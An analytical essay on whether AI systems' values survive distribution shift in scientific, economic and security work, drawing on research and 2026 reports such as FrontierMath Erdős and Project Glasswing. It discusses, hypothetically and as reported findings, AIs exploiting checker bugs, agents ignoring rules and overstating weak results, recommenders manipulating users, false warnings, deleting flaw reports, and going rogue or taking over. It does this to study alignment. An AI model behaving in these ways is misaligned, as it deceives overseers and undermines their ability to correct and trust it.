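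In this arrangement, one service proposes compounds, another predicts how each will change the PET scans, and a third ranks them by how much tumour disappears from the scans. The compound that hides tumours from the scans therefore ranks first. The fault is in the score, and no component planned to fool anybody or disfavoured honest results. Drexler accepts that systems which give people what they think they want can still do great harm, and here he would rely on the people who oversee clinical work to catch the error. His scheme doesn't stop a proxy from going wrong, but it limits the harm that can follow, because a ranking service that is wrong about a compound has no way to acquire laboratories or edit records.

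Someone or something also has to decide what the services should do next. When researchers discover something like the squid giant axon, a person or system must see that it makes a new experiment possible, drop the old plan and assign the new work. Christiano expects people to do much of this at first. As they hand it over to the coordinating system, that system takes on the job that Gillen and Barnett describe, even if the services it coordinates are modest.

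How soon they hand it over depends partly on how much speed they want. Gillen and Barnett argue that when one bottleneck in a complex project is removed, the next one sets the pace, so a dramatic speed-up needs a system that can deal with nearly all of them. If services do 90% of the work 100 times faster and people do the other 10% at the old speed, the project takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of its original time, a speed-up of about nine times. That would cut a 30-year effort to just over three years, which most people would call transformative. But Gillen and Barnett have a speed-up of 30 times in mind for AI alignment research, and they are right that this would require handing over nearly everything, because people could keep at most about 3% of the work even if the services did the rest instantly.

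### New answers in a familiar setting

In 2026, AI systems began to produce new mathematics in bulk, which partly tests both views. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 open conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

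In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated tries, Astra solved 5, at a cost of over $220,000 in computing. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems between them had solved 17, and many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

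That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American as reporting that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

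OpenAI's AI-written math papers claim to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and to answer a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed either result when IBTimes Australia published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It's too early to say how many of the results are right, but there is no longer any doubt that AI can prove things nobody had proved before.

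This weakens one assumption in the argument, Gillen and Barnett's suggestion that the decades of work humans have put into cancer set a lower bound on how much work a cure requires. Mathematicians had also put years into some of these problems, and Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in 15 hours for $218. At least in mathematics, past human effort is a poor guide to how long a machine will need.

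The results also show why a new answer should be distinguished from a new setting. An answer is new if nobody has produced it before, while a setting is new if something has changed in what the system can do, what it has learned since training, or how people check and use its work. Epoch AI gave each model the same setting for every problem. The model worked in a container with no network access, with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, some standard software and a tool that showed how much of its $300 and 72 hours was left. It could write proofs and run code, and the attempt ended when the checker accepted a proof or the budget ran out. This process is the same whether the model is proving a famous conjecture or a homework exercise. The developers haven't published enough about training to establish how closely it matched this setting, but models are very commonly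 trained by having them solve problems and using a program to check the answers.

In such a setting, a system that favours true proofs and one that favours accepted proofs do the same thing almost all the time, but they would behave differently if they found a bug in the checker. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs and uses a checker built to withstand attempts to cheat, so this is a real version of the puzzle-solving example. A system might have left the checker alone only because it thought the checker was sound. Discovering a bug could then change its behaviour even if everything else stayed the same. So familiar surroundings don't rule out a value-relevant shift, but the likely damage in this case is a false proof that somebody later has to retract.

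The tasks were bounded and easy to score, as Drexler and Christiano both expected. But one general model handled number theory, geometry and mathematical physics, where Drexler had expected specialised services. It also mostly did so without the large collaborative projects that Christiano described. The limits on each task kept the work contained, since the model itself was far from narrow.

### A theorem and a laboratory programme

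Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded what the agent wrote.

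The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested sensible hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent and ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

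Most of this is capability failure in Langosco and colleagues' sense. The ignored rules are harder to classify. A rule that an agent drops partway through a week looks a little like a constraint outside the agent's main goal, but an agent that had lost track of the rule would behave the same way, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't set out to distinguish these two cases. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They plan to test newer models.

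The experiment gives a reason not to hand a whole research programme to agents like these. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a programme would be dangerous, because the behaviour of systems that can't yet do hard, open-ended science doesn't show how systems that can do it would behave. Christiano also never expected early systems to work without people.

An attempt at a theorem starts with a fixed model and a fixed library and ends within 72 hours, whereas the cancer system, in the programme's third year, carries forward three years of its own results, including some that no reviewer has read. The agent in Epoch AI's container can write files and run code, while the cancer system can order compounds and recommend which trials continue. If it does well, the agency will probably let it do more. The checker rejects a wrong proof, and the money spent on the attempt is lost, but a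 wrong treatment may take years to show up in patients' survival, and by then many other decisions will depend on it.

People can also repeat an attempt at a theorem. According to Epoch AI, Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. Anyone worried about how it behaved in that setting could run it another hundred times to check. Nobody can rerun the cancer programme from its first year with the same patients and hospitals.

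Even so, on most days in the laboratory the system would read scans, fit models to data and schedule equipment, much as it did in training. It would meet new settings at particular moments, such as when it learned that a safeguard didn't work, gained a new power, or got so far ahead of its reviewers that their approval was no longer a reliable check. The flaws that Gillen and Barnett describe would also show at these moments. For science, step 2 of the argument is more convincing as a claim about these moments than about the work as a whole.

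Mathematics won't stay isolated either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If that trend continues, mathematicians will increasingly build on results that few people have read closely, and a system working on a new theorem will rely on more results it hasn't verified.

An agency could make its laboratory more like the theorem setting by erasing the system's memory between assignments, keeping it off the network and asking it only bounded questions. This would provide many of Drexler's protections, but people would have to connect one assignment to the next, and someone would have to recognize when a finding, such as an odd squid, justified changing the plan.

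## Economic tasks: systems that change their own inputs

This kind of isolation doesn't suit most economic work. A system that sets prices or approves loans is useful because people act on its outputs, and their reactions become part of the data it sees next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs.

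The shift can be welcome. If a crash alarm works, drivers brake when they hear it, and crashes become rarer in the alarm's data. The shift can also cause unintended harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their treatment because of this prediction would put them in danger, and its later records would look quite different.

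In both cases the shift is a side effect, since nothing in training rewarded the system for causing it. Krueger and colleagues worry more about shifts that raise the system's score. Their main example is a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its readers, but also by making them easier to predict, either by driving away those with mixed tastes or by showing people one topic until they want little else. The same gain in accuracy earns the same score whichever method produces it.

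A recommender can't influence readers while it trains on recorded clicks, so a system that favours understanding its readers behaves the same as one that favours having predictable readers. Once deployed, the recommender can influence readers, and the two kinds of system can behave differently. This makes the shift to deployment value-relevant even if the first day's readers are exactly like those in the records.

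### Two small tests

Developers often try to prevent this by training a system to optimize only for the current click. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to respond to it even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. They built two very simple environments to test how well incentives stay hidden, and called them unit tests after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

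In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Guessing zero for each minimizes the average squared error in the current round, but a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current error and lowers the next round's error by the other number's variance. A learner fails the test if it accepts the higher error now to reduce its error later.

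The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Training used only the current reward, so the agent should have defected every time. Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

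Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (learning that adjusts the learning process). It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and varies their learning settings. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the score was the same as before. A learner that happens to cooperate tends to have good recent results, so the selection step copies it.

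Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed the second test even without meta-learning. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) with the reward for defecting after defecting (−0.5).

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that a different learner gets the benefit of any investment. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. The method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

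In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further, but the extra change appeared only in systems with over 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues had built the shift in interests into the environment, so they showed that a change in training can increase it, not that real recommenders behave this way. The unit tests are more useful for step 3 of the argument, because in them a routine choice about how to tune a learner determined which behaviour it acquired, even though the developers' scoring stayed the same.

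### When refitting settles

Shifts in the data can matter even when nobody rewards them, because firms regularly refit their models on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the example of a bank that charges risky-looking applicants more interest. The higher rate makes those applicants more likely to default, so the bank's next dataset partly reflects its earlier predictions.

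They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The bank then refits:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t)

A model is stable if refitting returns the same model. Whether refitting reaches one depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
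- Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the loss responds. If the model or a data point changes by some amount, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times that amount.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss. If γ is positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl and each dataset has one best model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, refitting converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never converge. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A forecast that starts at 1 then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

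They also simulated a bank using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants responded to each new model by altering three features, including their number of open credit lines, to look safer. The bank's model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but not when they could change a lot.

The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy case. Suppose a system forecasts how many thousand doses of a drug hospitals will order each month. Patients need 10 thousand, but a high forecast makes hospitals fear a shortage, so they order e extra doses for every dose in the forecast. Each month the system adopts last month's orders as its new forecast:

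next forecast = 10 + e × current forecast

With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the theorem guarantees that the forecast settles if e is below 1.

| Refit | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.68 |

With e = 0.5, the distance to 20 halves every month. With e = 1.2, each increase is 20% larger than the one before, and the forecast grows without limit.

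So a system can strongly affect its own data and still settle. At 20 thousand doses a month, the forecast itself causes half the orders. But this outcome is wasteful, because no patient needs those 10 thousand doses. A developer who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the forecast matches the orders exactly.

Refitting can even lead to the worst model available, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example. In a simple version, the data sit at εθ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, so once the data have responded, the model's loss is (½ − ε)θ². With ε = 0.75 this is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Refitting multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ moves steadily towards zero.

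The toy case also can't show whether the system's values held throughout, because it tracks only one number and assumes a fixed loss. A system that favours patients getting their drugs could produce the same forecasts as one that favours accurate forecasts. The two might behave differently if they could also send shortage warnings, since the one that favours accuracy could use a well-timed false warning to make orders easier to predict.

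Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which divides the right-hand side of the update by 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 1, each new forecast is 5 + 0.6 times the current one, and the forecast settles at 12.5 thousand doses. Hospitals would respond to that forecast by ordering 25 thousand, twice the predicted amount. Hardt says his method preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers, so it may be fine for ranking videos but is no use for deciding how much medicine to order.

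He also shows that a firm can measure steady feedback from two refits. In the toy case, the feedback is (36.4 − 22)/(22 − 10) = 1.2, so the firm would see the problem long before the forecasts became absurd. The method stops working if people's reactions change over time.

Hardt assumes that deployment may change how often each kind of case occurs, but can't introduce new kinds or eliminate existing ones. His guarantees therefore cover familiar cases in new proportions, while the argument about transformative AI concerns kinds of cases that were absent before. Lending can also break the assumption by eliminating a kind of case. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops in which some groups gradually disappear from the training data. If a bank refuses every applicant from one trade, it never learns who would have repaid, and those applicants are out of distribution if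 it changes its policy.

### Models working on what models made

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise its own summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. Each round of training changed the model's summaries, and therefore its inputs at higher levels. They identified this as auto-induced distribution shift and thought it was more severe at higher levels, although they didn't measure it systematically.

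They dealt with it by training the lower levels first. Better summaries of passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, and a model trained only on the first few passages and one summary of them could already summarize whole books. Most of its book summaries still fell short of human ones, but the feedback was manageable, and a person could trace any suspicious statement back to the novel.

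Training a model on text that earlier models wrote creates a longer loop. Hardt considers an idealised case in which a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh text from a fixed source. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the source by λ. With only 10% fresh text, the gap falls to a tenth after about 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old generated text in a growing pool, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so each further tenfold reduction requires the number of rounds to grow by a factor of ten billion. Both results hold only if the source stays independent of the model, and such a source is harder to find when people write with AI.

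Code is the clearest current example of such a changed input. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of contributions in September.

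These are the companies' own numbers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution and that the figure comes from unverified internal records. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had disputed an earlier claim of 90%. Outside these companies, Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even if the companies' figures are far off, a model that edits their code now works with a lot of code written by earlier models.

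Most of this probably isn't value-relevant, since what counts as a bug doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Values are more likely to diverge in code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it have the same blind spot, "code that works" and "code that passes review" can diverge in cases where a human reviewer would have caught the problem. These figures are not evidence that this has happened.

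Elsewhere, people still do most of the checking. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 companies, in which AI agents made 10.8% of requests to merge code and 23.3% of review comments. After companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but merging took 49% longer and the number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly. Human review remained part of the process and prevented much of the expected gain.

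Agents also receive inputs from other agents. In an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed their own experiments and shared findings with agents working in parallel. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, whereas two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. So agents can build usefully on one another's findings when the goal stays fixed, but a high score on that goal is little evidence of the agents' values.

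AI output now also feeds into AI training. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to generate training data and automate safety audits. Some of Claude's output probably also reaches competitors' models. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers likely include labs that train their own models on Claude's responses.

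### How much feedback useful work needs

A back-office tool that matches a hospital's invoices to its orders barely affects its own inputs. Suppliers might tidy up their invoices to suit it, but they won't start selling different things. A million such tools could do enough clerical work to help meet Karnofsky's criterion about jobs, and the economy would change a great deal. Yet each tool would still process invoices that an accountant could check. Step 2 therefore has a gap for economic tasks, because systems can have a large effect on the world without having a large effect on their own inputs.

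A system that allocates credit across a market is different, because its decisions help determine which businesses survive to apply again. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the mathematics to cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If a share α doesn't respond, the feedback falls to (1 − α) times its full strength. If a system that made every loan in the market would face feedback of 1.2, and market share equals the share of data that responds, a lender with 1% of the market faces feedback of 0.012. Refitting is guaranteed to settle as long as the lender's share stays below about 83%. But if many lenders buy the same model from one developer, their shares have to be added together.

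Even well below that threshold, the lending system may raise its score by changing how its borrowers behave. In old loan records, selecting borrowers who prosper gives nearly the same results as selecting borrowers who repay. Once the system can design the loans, it might choose terms that make people cut back on food rather than miss a payment. Repayment rates would look excellent, and the system's next dataset would appear to confirm that its policy works.

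Developers could avoid much of this by selling only back-office tools, but competition may push them towards stronger feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using each model to build the next. A company selling shares has reasons to describe its plans this way, and the claim is about its commercial position, not what the economy needs. For lending, a regulator could cap the share of loans that any one model decides across all the banks that use it, without restricting the invoice tools.

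## Security tasks: from safe training to dangerous options

A cap on lending works only where a regulator has authority over the lenders, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument is about AI developers over whom nobody has enough authority. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, he argues that whoever first builds a very capable AI will have to use it to stop less careful developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Such a system could leave its training distribution even while the world looked the same, because its own abilities would have changed.

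### Why a harmless system isn't enough

A developer could build a system too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but won't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group that can.

So the leader has to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI developers train their models on. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as an example because every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme for polite political discussion, and because burning the chips would take slightly more power than the minimum a pivotal act requires.

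Yudkowsky then argues that no weak AI could do the job. If people knew how to stop every other developer, they could do it now, without AI. The other developers are about as capable as the leader and don't want to be stopped, so the AI would have to find a method that people weren't close to finding. An AI that can do that isn't safe by default. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this.

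This step has a gap, because people may understand how to do something and still be unable to do it because it takes too much labour. For example, nobody can afford to have experts check every line of every program that hospitals use. An AI that made this cheap would change what people can do without having to outwit anyone. Yudkowsky could answer that cheap labour won't stop a determined rival. He is surely right about burning GPUs, but he would have to make that argument separately for each task.

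If the task does need dangerous abilities, developers can't train the system in the usual way. They need to score bad results as well as good ones, but the first bad result from such a system might kill its operators. They have to train it where failure is survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where failure would be fatal.

Training directly on these tasks would be impractical even if it were safe. Nobody could pay for a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and a developer couldn't try a thousand times to burn the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The system's abilities therefore have to generalize from tasks that are practical to repeat, and its values have to generalize just as far.

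Yudkowsky adds that becoming more intelligent is itself a large distribution shift. It gives the system new options and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers fixed at a lower level of intelligence may come back. Paul Christiano disputes this because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

A shift can occur in familiar surroundings. Suppose the health agency has a second AI system, which repairs the software in its hospitals. In training, the system works on copies of the programs on isolated machines. It might learn to favour secure hospitals or a short list of known flaws. Either way, it repairs every flaw it finds, because each repair makes the hospitals safer and the list shorter. Then the agency connects the system to the live network. The programs are the same, but the system can now delete the flaw reports that hospital staff have filed. If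 it favours a short list, it has a reason to delete them.

The agency could have included the option to delete reports in training, since deleting them would be bad but not catastrophic. It couldn't have done the same with a catastrophic option. As with any situation absent from training, the system's behavior in training therefore doesn't guarantee how it will behave when it has that option in use. Developers can often fill such a gap by collecting the missing data, but here that would mean risking the catastrophe.

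### Inputs that nobody can safely test

Carlsmith describes the same problem more generally in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue and succeed. Developers train and test the AI on safe inputs, then rely on it to reject such options when dangerous inputs offer them. They can't check beforehand that it will, and if it causes a full loss of control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

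This version applies to any AI that people trust with an option to cause a catastrophe, whatever its purpose. It doesn't depend on a pivotal act or nanotechnology.

It also makes the problem smaller in one respect, because the AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one imaginable. If the hospital system never gets access to the power grid, it doesn't matter what it would do with that access. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by restricting the system's options as well as by improving its values. Carlsmith also doesn't think it's hopeless to get something right without a test. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt.

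Fewer inputs remain safe as the AI improves, even if its surroundings don't change. A long conversation is a safe test for a system that is bad at manipulating people, but perhaps not for one that is superb at it. A computer with ordinary security may be a safe place to run a system until the system becomes good enough at hacking to get out.

Carlsmith points out that the first exposure to dangerous inputs has to go well, and so does each later leap to a new set of them, with no room for mistakes. But success the first time is evidence that the developers' approach works, and the AI they have made safe can help them prepare for the next leap.

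To see how much evidence this is, suppose the developers think their training method is equally likely to be sound, with each leap failing 0.1% of the time, or fragile, with each leap failing 20% of the time.

| Successful leaps so far | Confidence that the method is sound | Chance that the next leap fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 56% | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% |

The first success is barely reassuring, because a fragile method would usually have succeeded too. Ten successes are much more reassuring, but on these assumptions the developers had only a 55% chance of getting that far. The calculation also treats all the leaps as alike, so the ten successes are weaker evidence if the next model has an ability that none of the earlier ones had.

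The developers can improve on this by learning more before the first leap. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that they have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can still learn from earlier failures. They can study small models of the problem and get plenty of feedback about what works. Yudkowsky also writes that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information", so the two disagree mainly about how much of it will still apply after the leap. Carlsmith adds that flaws in training may do limited damage, since a system that learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance.

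### One act or many

Carlsmith's problem arises only if somebody gives an AI dangerous options. Yudkowsky thinks a careful developer would have to do so in order to carry out a pivotal act, but Christiano considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided.

Christiano describes three ways well-behaved AI systems could reduce the risk from badly behaved ones. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here means easy gains, such as a million badly protected computers. No single contribution has to be decisive, and Christiano thinks that looking for a decisive one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI developers should do.

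Christiano also objects to what a pivotal act would require. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a developer has overwhelming hard power and uses it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the developer dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond and how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret. He thinks ordinary political influence is also unlikely to work, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival suggest.

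Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that institutions harm themselves by planning to shut down every other AI project by force, even nonviolent force. The plan frightens rivals and gives them more reason to hurry. Critch still wants the world to change course substantially, but through a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is a much more secure internet with equipment that physically shuts down hardware on which rogue AI appears to be running. One company could impose this on everyone, or states and companies could design, build and install the parts separately, each in its own territory.

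Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no single weak act would be enough, but disputes that the whole change has to come from one actor. Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague, and asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions. Dividing the work among many institutions makes it less alarming, but if the process has to cover everyone, somebody eventually has to deal with those who won't take part.

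Modest contributions face the same difficulty. Imagine ten developers who could each release a catastrophic AI. Nine are so careful that they never will, and the tenth has a 10% chance of doing so each year. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 65%, and making the nine more careful doesn't lower it. A contribution helps only if it changes what the tenth developer does or limits the damage its AI can cause.

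Alignment research changes what the tenth developer does if that developer uses it. Demonstrations of danger may lead a government to step in. Better defences, by contrast, don't need the developer's cooperation. If they stopped nine out of ten attempts at catastrophe, the ten-year risk would fall from 65% to just under 10% without any pivotal act. It is uncertain whether defences could ever be this good, particularly against an AI more capable than the systems that built them.

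### Repairing software in 2026

In 2026, developers began using AI for this kind of defence on a large scale, to find and repair vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use). In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large companies access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier model.

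Much of this work probably resembles training. The model reads a program, looks for a mistake, suggests a repair and runs tests. Developers can set up millions of such exercises on isolated machines, so the setting is familiar even when the flaw is new. A system that favours secure software and one that favours good test results would usually write the same repair.

The new element is the power a model gains by being good at security work. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose dangerous skill came with its ability to write code. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of link, comparing it to how nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI scanned a widely used operating system to get its flaws repaired, and that the scan also produced hundreds of working attacks. Each attack is an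 option the model wouldn't have had if it were worse at the job.

Whether that creates a dangerous input depends on what the model can reach. On an isolated machine with a copy of the code, it knows how to carry out an attack but can't reach a target. Anthropic also gives most customers the results of the model's scans without letting them operate it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This protects against misuse by customers but doesn't by itself limit what the model could do during a scan. It does show that people can get much of the benefit of a dangerous ability without making it widely available.

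Other security work is harder to isolate. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists simulated attacks and automated responses to threats among the jobs such models could do. Responding to a real intrusion may require a system to cut off computers, change passwords and block accounts on a live network, and anyone able to do that could also lock out the network's owners. A hospital could insist that a person approve each step, but if an attack takes minutes, waiting an hour for approval may mean losing the network. Microsoft (2026) advises customers that detecting and containing attacks quickly now matters as much as patching quickly. Attackers are also getting faster. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that some of them let AI agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion, and that at least one group no longer needs a person to turn a newly released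 patch into an attack.

### Does security improve without a decisive act?

The evidence so far is mixed. Companies are repairing their own code much faster. A week after its report on the operating system scan, Hackaday reported more than 5,100 Microsoft security fixes for the year, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before, and credited AI tools with both finding and fixing flaws.

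Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public record grew by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The totals were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

That ratio makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic counts the candidates in the larger number before anyone has checked them, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of recorded fixes. There is still a backlog, though. Anthropic says it is limited mainly by the number of people available to check findings, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Checking can also be tedious. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws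 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of the widely used program cURL went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding details, and he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

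Even an accurate count of repairs wouldn't directly measure security, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 99.4%. Repairing 50 flaws lowers that chance to 92%, and repairing 90 lowers it to 40%. On this model, most of the benefit comes when nearly all the flaws have been repaired, and open-source projects are far from that point.

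The model is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders find the same flaws, because the first repairs then remove the flaws that attackers were most likely to use. In a sign of such overlap, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, told users that other researchers had independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified. But overlap also makes delay more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an attack from public clues about a flaw, so projects need to repair flaws and release the fixes faster.

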